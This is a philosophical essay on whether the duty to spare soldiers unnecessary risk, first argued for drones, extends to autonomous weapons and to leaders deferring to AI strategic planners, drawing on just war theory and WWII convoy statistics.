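# Does the duty to spare soldiers unnecessary risk extend from drones to AI strategic decisions?

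## The principle of unnecessary risk and the argument for drones

The principle of unnecessary risk holds, roughly, that whoever orders a soldier to pursue a good goal must not expose that soldier to lethal danger that isn't necessary to achieve it. The American philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser set it out in "Moral Predators", a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. He argued from this principle that a state that fights justly has a duty to use armed drones instead of crewed aircraft wherever they can do the same work.

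Strawser had in mind remotely piloted drones, which have nobody aboard. A human pilot flies the aircraft from a distance and decides when it fires. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. An AI strategist is a system that recommends or makes decisions about whether to fight, for what ends, or how to commit a state's forces as a whole. Strawser's principle, though written about drones, is general in form. If commanders must use the safer aircraft when it does the job equally well, it can seem that they must also adopt the safer plan, even when an AI drew it up. Whether that follows depends a good deal on the exact wording of the principle.

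Strawser published during a steep rise in drone strikes. *The New Way of War* (Gross 2016), a law review article, cites the New America Foundation's count of American attacks in Pakistan, which rose from ten in 2004 to 2007 combined to 36 in 2008 and 122 in 2010. The CIA ran that campaign covertly, and some critics took Strawser to be defending it, which he denied. His argument belongs to just war theory, which separates the question of whether a state may go to war from the question of how it may fight. The principle of unnecessary risk is about how to fight, though it applies only where the fighting serves a good goal.

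### What the principle contains

Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the principle in full. If one person, X, orders another, Y, to pursue a "good goal G", X has a duty to Y, "other things being equal", to pick a way of reaching G that keeps Y out of potentially lethal danger. X's choice must also be just and must not leave the world worse off. X may put Y in such danger only if this "aids in the accomplishment of G in some way that cannot be gained" by safer means.

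X is whoever gives the order, and X carries the duty. The wording sets no limit on rank, so X could be a sergeant or a head of government. Y is the person under orders. If a soldier runs into the open to drag a comrade to cover without being ordered to, nobody has breached the principle. Placing the duty on X makes sense because a soldier ordinarily cannot refuse a lawful order on the grounds that the route looks dangerous, so the person who picks the route has to weigh the danger on the soldier's behalf.

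The goal G has to be good, or a "morally justified goal", as Jenkins (2014) puts it in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) argues that putting personnel at needless risk is negligent, but that an obligation to remove soldiers from danger looks much less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective. One could still think that a conscript in an unjust war has some claim on his officers not to waste his life, but that claim would need another basis, since Strawser's principle covers only orders to do good.

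Because the principle applies only "other things being equal", a commander who uses it compares ways of reaching G and looks for differences other than the danger to Y. The conditions about justice and the state of the world cover two kinds of difference. Under the first, a commander may not protect a pilot by sacrificing civilian lives. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, treat fairness in the redistribution of risk as the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons. The second covers effects beyond the mission, including the temptation to use force too often because it has become easier to use. Walzer (2016) presses this worry in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*.

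The exception for useful risk is looser than it first looks. In the Second World War, the Japanese navy armed some submarines with the Kaiten, a torpedo steered by a volunteer pilot who had no chance of survival. According to Olsthoorn, this increased accuracy only minimally. Setting aside whether the goal was good, and assuming that no safer device offered the same accuracy, a literal reading of the exception would permit the Kaiten, because a slightly better aim does help to sink the ship. Strawser closes this gap just after the definition by requiring "some strong countervailing reason" for any potentially lethal risk, and a minimal gain in accuracy is not a strong reason. A commander therefore has to ask how much a risk contributes to the goal, as well as whether it contributes at all.

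In easy cases, the principle is close to a truism. Jenkins gives the example of a police department that sends a person to defuse a bomb although it has a robot that could do it. Hardly anyone would defend the department. The dispute over drones is about whether they are enough like the robot for the same reasoning to apply.

### From the principle to a duty to use drones

Strawser argues that military and political leaders must protect a person engaged in a justified act "to the greatest extent possible", as long as this does not interfere with their ability to act justly. A drone provides this protection because its pilot is somewhere else. The philosopher Erich Riesen quotes the resulting duty in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The duty applies to "any just action taken by a given military". If the military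 can fly drones instead of crewed aircraft "without a significant loss of capability", it has an ethical obligation to do so.

In Jenkins's formulation, we must minimize risk to our soldiers in pursuing a justified goal if we can do so without sacrificing some greater value. Deploying a drone usually reduces that risk and usually sacrifices no greater value, so deploying drones is sometimes obligatory. This conclusion is weaker than Strawser's, because premises about what usually happens show only that the duty sometimes holds. Strawser states a duty that holds in every case that meets its conditions. The practical result is much the same, but Strawser's version requires a commander to check the conditions each time rather than rely on the general record of drones.

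Many of Strawser's readers overlooked how much his argument depends on the action being just. He had to repeat this condition in the *Guardian* in 2012, in a passage quoted by a commenter on *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments* (Bertram 2012). His claim was "entirely conditional", he wrote, and if American policy was unjust then so was the use of drones to carry it out. (He added that a false antecedent invalidates the whole claim. Strictly, the claim would still hold but would not apply.) Bertram accepts the logic but worries that, outside academic philosophy, listeners tend to remember the conclusion and forget the condition, especially when someone offers weak evidence that the condition is met. He complains that Strawser's main evidence that drones reduce civilian casualties was a brochure from an Israeli arms manufacturer. His concern is a fair warning about public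 debate, where an interested party can always claim that a duty's demanding conditions are met, but it is not an objection to the principle.

Capability is harder to establish because it varies with the place and the day. An enemy may jam the radio link between pilot and drone. There may be too few trained people. Gross reports an estimate that one Predator or Reaper needs about thirty people to operate it and another eighty to analyse what it sends back, a burden that limited American drone use over Syria. He also describes conditions in which a cruder weapon outperforms a more advanced one. Dust from earlier explosions, or a building with a lot of glass, can scatter the laser that guides a Hellfire missile, and a helicopter's unguided cannon may then be more accurate. In any of these cases, a commander could send a crew without breaching the principle, provided that using the drone would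 mean a significant loss of capability. A trivial loss would not excuse sending a crew, which matches what Strawser's demand for a strong reason implies about the Kaiten.

A state may have no drones because it chose not to buy them. Its commanders may then truthfully report that they have no safer means, even though their pilots are in danger because of a ministry's decision years earlier. Gross asks how far the legal duty he defends, to use drones, extends and whether it includes a duty to develop or procure them. He leaves the answer to accumulating practice.

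Gross's legal duty has a different basis from Strawser's moral one. Gross finds no treaty or customary rule that obliges states to use drones, but he derives an obligation from the general law of armed conflict, chiefly from the requirement that attackers take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. He says the law does not require pinpoint accuracy against enemy troops spread across a desert with no civilians for miles. His main reason for requiring drones therefore does not apply there. Strawser's reason still applies, because the crew of an aircraft over the desert could be shot down.

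### The same strike with and without a pilot aboard

Suppose a state is fighting a just war and a commander has orders to destroy a fuel depot, a lawful target with no civilians nearby. She can send either a drone or an aircraft with a crew of two. Both carry the same guided bomb, and in either case the same officer studies the same images and makes the same decision to release it. On the available intelligence, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the depot either way, and the enemy has a 1 in 200 chance of shooting the aircraft down.

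If a shootdown kills the crew, each crewed sortie carries an expected loss of 2 × 1/200, or one hundredth of a life. Over a hundred such strikes that comes to one death on average. With the drone the figure is zero. Write *s* for the chance of achieving the goal and *r* for the lethal risk to the person under orders. X must then choose the drone over the crewed aircraft if three things hold:

- *s*(drone) is not significantly lower than *s*(crewed)
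- the drone is no worse as regards justice or the state of the world
- *r*(drone) is lower than *r*(crewed)

The drone in this case matches the crewed aircraft in every respect except that it spares the pilot from danger, so the commander should choose it if the pilot's life has any positive value. She does not have to decide how much that life is worth, which is much of why the argument is persuasive. If a poor radio link reduced the drone's chance of success to 60 per cent, sending the crew would substantially improve the chance of success, and she would be permitted to send them. At 89 per cent, she would have to judge whether a difference of one percentage point is significant, and Strawser gives no formula for that. Changing who decides to fire would also complicate the comparison, because the two options would no longer differ only in the danger to the pilot.

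Real choices are rarely as simple as the fuel depot example, and some of the complications favour drones. First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral* quotes Strawser's *Guardian* piece, where he calls drones morally preferable if they are more discriminate than less precise weapons that expose their operators to greater risk. Olsthoorn points out that a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft, which gives its operators a better view of who is on the ground. But he also grants critics that states have used drones where crewed aircraft were out of the question, as in targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen, and that the realistic alternative there was no strike at all. The principle compares means to a goal that X has already ordered Y to pursue. It addresses whether X should have given the order only by requiring that the goal, G, be good.

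The principle can be outweighed even when all its conditions hold. Strawser calls it "a strong at first view moral principle", as quoted by Riesen on the Blog of the APA, and allows that strong enough moral reasons can override it. Those reasons can come from outside the mission, whereas the exception for useful risk concerns what the soldier's exposure contributes to the mission. Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the principle, and in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* (2012) he insisted on "a human agent involved who's morally responsible".

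### The objection from riskless killing

Other critics object to the pilot's safety, which Strawser counts in the drone's favour. On this view, soldiers may kill because they also put themselves in danger, and a pilot who kills from an office has given up something essential to the profession. The feeling is old. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade the use of archers and slingers against Christians, and Gross quotes the military lawyer G.I.A.D. Draper as saying that churchmen and knights hated the crossbow because it "enabled a man to strike without the risk of being struck". A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Susan Sontag wrote that the word "cowardly" fitted those who kill from beyond the range of retaliation better than it fitted the hijackers.

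Defenders of drones answer that neither side in a war owes the other equal odds. Olsthoorn discusses Robert Graves, who as a soldier in the First World War declined to shoot an enemy he saw bathing. The political scientist Yvonne Chiu, whom Olsthoorn cites, thinks such reluctance rests on a category mistake, because combatants have no right to equal opportunity. She adds that sparing easy targets can prolong a war and so increase the total harm. Jenkins argues that artillery and cruise missiles also let soldiers kill from far away, yet few people think those weapons wrong in themselves. Strawser places drones in "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

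As a reply to the complaint about fairness this seems right to me.

It is less effective against a version that Walzer gave in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). There he requires soldiers to try to reduce civilian casualties and to accept costs to themselves in doing so, and he treats their acceptance of risk as the sign that they mean it. A drone pilot cannot give that sign. Olsthoorn replies that if the drone is also safer for the local population, a commander who sends a crewed aircraft instead endangers both her crew and the civilians just to prove valour. He would define soldiers more by their restraint in using violence than by physical courage. He also notes that Walzer left out the phrase about accepting costs in a 2009 restatement.

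Two qualifications remain after this reply. First, drone pilots still risk post-traumatic stress and moral injury (lasting distress over what one has done or witnessed), although the principle concerns only lethal risk. Second, public revulsion can have military effects whether or not it is well founded. The military ethicist George Lucas, whom Olsthoorn follows here, thinks that the political and strategic harm of riskless killing may sometimes outweigh the tactical gain. A Pakistani Taliban commander claimed that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers. He had an interest in saying so, but if the claim were even roughly true, this effect would count as a loss of capability in Strawser's own terms.

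### Levels of decision and kinds of risk

Lucas's contrast between tactical gains and strategic drawbacks relies on a distinction that armed forces use widely. Tactical decisions concern how a unit fights a particular engagement, such as which aircraft attacks a depot and from what direction. Operational decisions arrange many engagements into a campaign, for example by choosing to cut an army's fuel supply before attacking its bridges. Strategic decisions settle whether to fight, for what ends, or how to commit the state's forces as a whole. A decision's level depends on its content, not on the rank of the person who makes it, so a president who approves a single air strike may be making a tactical choice.

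An operation can succeed tactically but fail strategically. Gross cites the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual, which warns that an operation that kills five insurgents is counterproductive if the collateral damage leads to the recruitment of fifty more. Strawser's case for drones is tactical. It concerns means of force, the weapons and vehicles soldiers use to carry out an order, and it takes the order as given.

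The principle concerns evidence-relative risk, which is the risk of an option given the evidence available when someone chooses it, whatever the outcome turns out to be. Suppose the commander in the fuel depot case sends the crew although the drone would have done equally well, and everyone comes home because the enemy's gunners happen to be asleep. She still did wrong, because on her evidence she exposed two people to a 1 in 200 chance of death for nothing. Now suppose that the drone's link is jammed, sending the crew is justified, and a missile battery that no reasonable search would have found kills them both. She has not breached the principle, even though the outcome is terrible.

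A duty meant to guide orders has to use evidence-relative risk, because nobody giving an order knows how it will turn out. A commander who could easily have asked for newer images of the site, and did not, can still be criticized for having poor evidence as well as for how she acted on it. For aircraft, at least, good evidence is available, because air forces fly similar sorties many times and count their losses.

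## From remotely piloted drones to autonomous weapons

A drone keeps its pilot out of range of enemy fire, but a person still decides when it shoots and may live with that decision for years. An autonomous weapon would make that decision itself. Riesen, writing on the Blog of the APA, divides an engagement into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and much modern military technology leaves only the choice of target to a human. Supervised autonomous weapons carry out all four steps while a human watches and can stop them, as the US Navy's Aegis Combat System does in one of its modes. The Israeli Harpy has an unsupervised setting in which it flies over a limited area, looks for military radars and attacks them.

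If the principle of unnecessary risk requires a commander to choose a drone over a crewed aircraft, it may also require her to choose an autonomous weapon over the drone.

### Why Strawser stopped at drones

In 2010 Strawser considered the objection that states should give up drones because they would lead to autonomous weapons, which are impermissible. As The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024) recounts, he replied that nobody had proved drones would lead to autonomous weapons, and he advised Western nations to ban autonomous weapons but keep developing drones. It was more awkward for him that his own principle might require autonomous weapons. He answered that the principled objections to such weapons outweigh that principle.

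On this answer, the principle still counts in favour of autonomous weapons wherever they would spare soldiers, because a reason still has weight when a stronger one overrides it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) acknowledged this in a footnote to *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, writing that an argument analogous to the one for drones supports an obligation to deploy fully autonomous weapons, and that they found it compelling. Strawser's refusal therefore depends on how strong the objections are.

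### Whether a machine can judge

Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove. A complaint about poor target recognition no longer applies once recognition improves. They argued that because programmers build machines out of explicit instructions, a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could write that judgment down as a complete set of rules. They held that moral judgment does not reduce to rules, and that no machine will therefore ever have it. They drew on the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle the rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically would strike us as wrong. For example, a rule against firing on anyone near a white flag needs an exception for the gunner who keeps shooting beside one, and that exception will soon need exceptions of its own.

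John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), doubts the premise that programmers must state the rules in advance. In machine learning, engineers give a system many sample cases and let it infer its own principles. Developers now build most capable AI systems this way. The argument from rules therefore no longer shows that such systems cannot have moral judgment, though they may still lack it.

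Danaher also asks how much it would matter if machines did lack judgment. Purves and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier who takes a camera for a rifle makes an empirical mistake, one who fires too late makes a practical mistake, and one who gives weight to the wrong moral reasons makes a moral mistake. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. Danaher imagines a soldier of sound judgment who picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 per cent of the time. In a hundred attacks, the machine would wrong fifteen fewer targets. It would be hard to justify using the soldier to those fifteen by citing the quality of his reasons.

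The 2015 paper's further objection in this case is that a machine that does the right thing still does not do it for the right reasons. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes its main example, in which a sociopath joins the army of a state defending itself against invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers and follows the rules about civilians and proportionate force, but the harm he does does not matter to him. The 2015 paper argues that anyone uneasy about sending him to war should be equally uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon.

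Dombrovszki replies that just war theory traditionally requires right intention of those who take a state to war, and that in battle it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. This seems a good reply for a weapon under orders. The sociopath is also disturbing partly because he is a person who ought to care about the people he kills, and a machine that cannot care has not failed in the same way. Purves and his co-authors allow that their objection could be outweighed if a weapon performed significantly better, morally, than human soldiers, but not if it performed only as well.

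### Riesen's extended principle

Riesen argues that a weapon need only match human performance. He accepts that autonomy does little to reduce lethal risk, since a drone pilot in Nevada is already about as safe as a combatant can be. But soldiers face other dangers, including depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and guilt. He therefore extends Strawser's principle to cover "moral, psychological, and lethal risk", so that a state should spare its soldiers any of these risks that the mission does not require. Moral risk is the danger of deserving blame for a wrong.

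Riesen (2022), in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that a state fighting justly ought to deploy autonomous weapons if they comply with the laws of war at least as reliably, on average, as weapons with a human making the decision. His premises are that such weapons would expose soldiers to less moral and psychological risk, and that no other feasible means would achieve the same reduction. He calls the obligation prima facie, meaning that stronger reasons could defeat it. He adds a second obligation, to develop the weapons for the sake of the people on the other side. A machine can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, and the engineer John Canning has proposed one that would attack weapons and leave their owners alive. Riesen admits that this benefit does not depend on autonomy alone, because a remotely piloted machine can also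 wait without endangering its operator.

The duty's extension to psychological harm is easy to accept. If two ways of destroying a target differ only in that one leaves the operator with lasting trauma, the commander should choose the other, for much the same reason that she should avoid getting him killed. How much trauma autonomous weapons would prevent is an empirical question. Riesen thinks shared responsibility protects people from trauma, but he calls this a hunch.

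Moral risk is harder to assess, and Riesen supports the idea with a thought experiment. In a just war, the United States is considering a drone strike on a house that contains three high-level terrorists and three civilians. A commander could decide alone, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders could hear the case and decide by blind majority vote. Neither option endangers American troops, and both are equally likely to reach the right decision. Suppose that either would wrongly approve the strike. Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the blame.

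Riesen argues that it is better to spread culpability across many people than to concentrate it in one, even if the total is the same. He compares culpability to pain. The badness of pain grows faster than its intensity, so it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100 units. He proposes that the badness of culpability likewise grows faster than the amount one person carries, but only in proportion to the number of people who carry it.

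Sharing a decision among a panel can reduce the total badness of culpability if the blame divides among its members. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the badness of a person's culpability is the square of its amount. If one commander carries one unit, the badness is 1. If eleven panellists carry 1/11 of a unit each, the total badness is 11 × (1/11)², or 1/11.

Blame often does not divide like this. When six people beat a man to death, each is guilty of a killing, not a sixth of one. If the panel approves the strike by six votes to five, only the six are to blame, and each carries a share *f* of the lone commander's blame, the total badness is 6*f*². This is less than the commander's 1 only if *f* is below about 0.41. Yet any one of the six could have stopped the strike by voting the other way, so it is not clear why each should bear less than half the commander's blame. If each bears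 all of it, the total is six times the commander's. A curve steeper than the square would raise the threshold for *f*, but Riesen would still need to argue that voting with others makes each person less culpable.

The analogy is also weak because pain is bad for whoever feels it, whatever its cause, whereas culpability depends on what a person has done. The distress of feeling guilty, rather than culpability itself, plausibly grows more than proportionally, and Riesen has already counted that distress as psychological risk. Spreading the blame also does not help the three civilians, and it may make people less careful. Riesen grants that diffused responsibility might affect how drone pilots behave, but says it cannot affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. It could still affect the engineers who test the weapon and the officers who decide where to release it.

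The claim about culpability is therefore too weak to support the extension, but the claim about psychological harm still stands. The drone and the target are the same in both versions of the example and only the decider changes, so Riesen has in effect applied the principle to a means of decision, the person or procedure that decides what to order.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Riesen assumes that blame for a weapon's mistakes will fall on someone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow denied this in 2007, in an argument that Simpson and Müller set out in order to answer it. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to charge:

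- The designers built the machine to learn and adapt, so they could neither predict nor control what it did.
- The commander gave a lawful order, and officers do not answer for a subordinate's decision to disobey.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. A machine that could suffer would probably have a moral status of its own, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would gain nothing morally.

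The laws of war require that someone be responsible for killings, so Sparrow concludes that states may not use weapons that will routinely kill without anyone being responsible. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act for reasons but are not competent enough to be fully responsible.

Simpson and Müller use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is plainly responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. It is negligent to give anyone a dangerous tool they are not competent to use, even if they are nearly competent, as when an adult hands a learner driver the car keys and stays at home. Likewise, commanders and politicians who release a weapon that is not competent to recognise surrender are responsible for what it does.

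Even a weapon that is good enough may occasionally fail. For such cases, Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering, the degree of reliability that a system must meet given its value, the cost of building it and the harm if it fails. If a bridge with a five-tonne limit collapses under a seven-tonne truck, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But if the bridge meets its standard and falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, the deaths, though tragic, may be nobody's fault, because making it strong enough to survive would have taken resources that could do more good elsewhere.

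For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the product meets its safety standard. The malaria drug mefloquine, for example, can cause hallucinations. If the standard allows them in no more than one patient in a thousand, regulators need figures for everyone who took the drug. If the drug meets the standard, nobody is to blame when a patient hallucinates, though the manufacturer remains responsible in the sense that it may owe the patient compensation. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of an autonomous weapon that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. They accept that nobody would then be to blame for some wrongful deaths, but deny that this alone makes the weapon impermissible.

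One might object that bridge users benefit from the bridge, while civilians in an enemy country get nothing from a weapon that protects someone else's soldiers. Simpson and Müller respond that the weapon must expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Reducing total deaths is not enough. In a case they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would cut the total to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million of those people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. Those people could reasonably object. A weapon that lowers the risk for civilians and removes it for the soldiers makes everyone safer, though not equally.

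Simpson and Müller's test is stricter than Riesen's. A weapon that only matches human performance meets his condition but fails theirs, because it leaves civilians no safer. Their baseline may also be too generous. If a state already has drones that endanger civilians less than its crewed aircraft do, the fair comparison for an autonomous weapon is with the drones. Strawser's wording supports the stricter test, because it forbids protecting soldiers by means that violate justice.

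Some weapons could plausibly pass. Simpson and Müller suggest machines that patrol a border and attack only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Sparrow himself later granted in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged. He still supported a prohibition, arguing that how we treat enemies expresses respect or the lack of it.

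### Choosing within a task and choosing the task

In all the more persuasive examples, humans have set the task. Before a Harpy flies, people have decided to fight, chosen the area and settled that enemy radars are the target. The machine chooses which radar to attack and when. Riesen says that such weapons "inherit their goals from us", and Simpson and Müller's tolerance level is meant for systems whose programmers have fixed their goals. A commander can then compare human and machine choice much as she compared the crewed aircraft with the drone, by asking which option achieves the same goal with less danger to civilians and less harm to her own people. The principle can therefore favour letting a machine choose, as well as sending a drone instead of a crewed aircraft, if the weapon's record is good enough.

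None of this shows that a machine should choose the task. Strawser's principle assumes that the goal has already been chosen, but deciding whether to fight at all involves choosing the goal. Setting a tolerance level also requires agreement on what counts as failure. Everyone agrees that a weapon sent to destroy tanks has failed if it hits a school bus, but people can disagree for decades about whether a war was a mistake.

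Just war theory also requires a proper authority, such as a legitimate government, to make the decision to go to war. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) rejects the political theorist Heather Roff's argument that using autonomous weapons makes even a defensive war disproportionate. But he finds it unclear whether a machine that began hostilities with no human involved could meet the authority requirement. A better record of choosing targets would not settle this, because the requirement concerns who decides as well as how good the decision is. If an AI strategist only made recommendations, the government would keep its authority, at least as long as it remained free to refuse them.

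## The argument that the principle also covers decisions

A government that can refuse an AI strategist's advice keeps its authority, but it may wrong its soldiers by refusing. Suppose a headquarters has an AI system whose plans have for years achieved the same objectives as the staff's plans, with fewer deaths. The system recommends one plan, but the commander distrusts it and orders another. If it was wrong to send a crew to the fuel depot when a drone would have done as well, her order may be wrong for the same reason.

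Nobody seems to have applied Strawser's principle to command or strategy by name, so the argument that follows is a reconstruction. It concerns two ways of treating the AI's advice. A leader defers when she adopts a recommendation because the AI made it, even though her own judgment disagrees. She overrides when she rejects the recommendation and acts on her own judgment. The argument has five premises:

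1. Whoever orders soldiers to pursue a just goal owes them a choice of means that does not expose them to needless lethal risk.
2. The way a leader chooses a plan is one of those means.
3. The AI's plan would achieve the same just goal at least as well as the leader's own, with less lethal risk to the people under orders.
4. The leader has sufficient evidence of this.
5. No stronger reason counts against following the AI's plan.

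Therefore, a leader who overrides the AI wrongs the people whom her own plan exposes to the extra risk.

Premise 1 restates Strawser's principle, and premise 5 reflects his admission that stronger reasons can outweigh it. Premise 2 is needed for the principle to cover a choice between means of decision, such as a commander's own judgment and an AI's. It looks almost trivial in easy cases. A commander who sends troops down a mined road when a clear one leads to the same town has plainly chosen a bad means, and she can see for herself which road is safer. In the hard cases, the AI's plan looks worse to her, and her only reason to think it safer is that the AI produced it, so she has to choose between her judgment and the AI's.

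Later sections test premise 2 against the differences between plans and weapons, premises 3 and 4 against the evidence on AI planning, and premise 5 against the possibility of vast, irreversible errors.

### Unnecessary compared with what

Whether a risk is unnecessary depends on what else the leader could have done. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2012) works out how to compare such alternatives when a defender harms an attacker. He does not discuss the risks a commander imposes on her own troops, but the same kind of comparison applies to them.

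On the simple view, a harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm. Lazar shows that this fails when the options have different chances of success. Suppose a defender can shoot his attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 0.5 chance. The simple view requires him to disarm her, because that might work. One repair would let him maximize his chance of survival first, within the limits of proportionality, and only then minimize the harm. But this would let him kill her just to raise his chance of survival from 0.85 to 0.9.

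Lazar therefore gives up fixed thresholds and compares the options in pairs. For each pair, he asks whether one option's extra protection justifies its extra harm. If one option inflicts 10 units of harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 15 to avert 14, the second fails the test because it adds five units of harm to avert only four more.

Suppose a commander has to take a bridge. Her plan has an 80 per cent chance of success, with 50 expected deaths among her soldiers. The AI's plan has the same chance of success, with 30 expected deaths. The 20 additional deaths expected under her plan would achieve nothing. If her plan had an 85 per cent chance of success, she would have to decide whether the extra five percentage points were worth 20 lives, which would depend on how much the bridge mattered. Premise 3 covers the easier case, in which the AI's plan is at least as good on both counts.

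Lazar writes, "Necessity compares only actually available options". Before the headquarters had the AI system, the commander's plan may have been the best anyone could find, and she would have wronged nobody by ordering it. The same order can become wrong once she has a safer plan. A plan does not count as available if it arrives too late or if her troops lack the training to carry it out.

As with the fuel depot, the comparison depends on the evidence available at the time. In one of Lazar's cases, a defender kills an attacker without knowing that a hidden button under his own desk would have raised a barrier between them. The killing still counts as necessary, because nobody could expect him to know about the button. Likewise, a commander does not wrong her troops by missing a plan that only an AI system she had never heard of could have found.

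Lazar thinks the necessity standard has to be more permissive in war than in individual self-defence, because combatants often cannot tell whether the threat they face is unjustified or whether the people they attack have lost their protection. That reason doesn't apply to a commander's own troops. She has no grounds for discounting their interests, so a looser standard towards the enemy would not permit her to be careless with them.

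### Bad armour, bad generals and small convoys

A state wrongs its soldiers if it knowingly issues them defective armour when sound armour costs the same. Suppose a ministry can appoint either of two generals to lead a campaign. Both have reached their objectives in comparable operations, but the first lost three times as many soldiers as the second. The ministry knows this and appoints the first out of loyalty. The families of soldiers who die under him could make much the same complaint as the families of those who died in defective armour, that someone with power over the soldiers' lives had a safer way to do the same thing and did not use it.

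The general may have done his best, but the ministry is at fault because it chose who would do the planning. A leader who overrides a better AI strategist acts as both ministry and general, since she makes the worse plan and chooses to follow it.

Allied navies had to choose between methods in the Second World War, when German submarines, or U-boats, hunted merchant ships crossing the Atlantic. The Allies grouped the ships into convoys escorted by warships and had to decide how large each convoy should be. Merchant crews were civilians, but naval authorities controlled how the convoys sailed, so the duty in premise 1 plausibly covered the crews too.

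*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter in the US Navy's *Report No. 51*, examines 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Each convoy spent about seven days in the area, and together they lost 160 ships. The averages below exclude stragglers.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average sinkings per convoy | Average escorts per convoy |
|---|---|---|
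| 10–29 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 30–49 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 50–69 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

A convoy lost about one ship, whatever its size. The largest convoys had about three times as many ships as the smallest, so each of their ships faced about a third of the danger. They had nearly the same number of escorts as the smallest convoys.

The chapter explains that a U-boat can spot a convoy from farther away than a lone ship, but that the distance grows much more slowly than the number of ships. It assumes the distance grows roughly with the cube root of that number. On that assumption, a U-boat can detect a convoy of 64 ships from four times as far as a single ship, but it has one target to find instead of 64, so it makes a sixteenth as many contacts as it would if the ships sailed separately. Once a U-boat is in position, extra ships add little to what it can sink, because a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards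 passes through only three or four columns of ships, however many the convoy has.

The chapter acknowledges that losses were too few to put statistical significance beyond question, but British figures pointed the same way. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, convoys averaging 32 ships lost 2.5 per cent of their ships over two years, while those averaging 54 lost 1.1 per cent. The finding contradicted Royal Navy doctrine, according to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who worked on the problem for the Admiralty, expected resistance, and his unit gathered more evidence. Before recommending larger convoys, he asked himself which size he would want his own children to sail in. The navy took his advice.

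Losses then fell dramatically, according to the review, but larger convoys do not explain all of the fall. The American chapter reports that between August and December 1942, U-boats torpedoed 0.60 ships a day from threatened convoys with aircraft overhead and 1.75 a day from those without.

An admiral who had seen the figures on convoy size but kept convoys small out of habit would have sent crews to their deaths for no good reason, even if their ships and life jackets were sound. This is good support for premise 2, because the crews' danger depended on how the navy planned their voyages as well as on the equipment it gave them.

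No captain could have chosen on his own to sail in a convoy of 60 ships, because that depended on the other 59. Lazar describes a similar case, in which three people each face an attacker. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. In both cases, the group has an option that no member has alone. The Admiralty could organize shipping as a whole, so the duty to use the safer method fell mainly on it and not on the captains.

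The safer method also meant that ships delivered less cargo. In the chapter's example, a ship spends ten days at sea, and a move from 30-ship to 90-ship convoys lengthens its time in port from 15 days to 20. Each round trip then takes 30 days instead of 25, which cuts the cargo carried over a given period by about a sixth (the chapter's figure is 20 per cent). Sailing in convoy rather than alone could reduce cargo even more. By the chapter's estimate, American coastal ships in convoy in June 1943 carried only 69 per cent of what they could have carried alone.

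Losses eventually reversed that advantage. The chapter assumes that convoys lost 4 per cent of their ships for each month at sea and independent ships 20 per cent. On those figures, convoyed ships would have delivered more cargo in total only after six or seven months. Whether convoying significantly reduced capability therefore depended partly on how long the war would last, and could not be judged from the number of sinkings alone.

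Good methods can also go unused. Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer serving in the Royal Navy, wrote a mathematical analysis of convoy defence that appeared in print early in 1918. According to *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, nobody heeded it, and it stayed in the Admiralty's vaults until after the Second World War. Whether this neglect wronged anyone depends on premise 4. A single untested calculation is weaker evidence than the losses of 114 convoys, but if it indicated that many lives could be saved, there was reason to test it.

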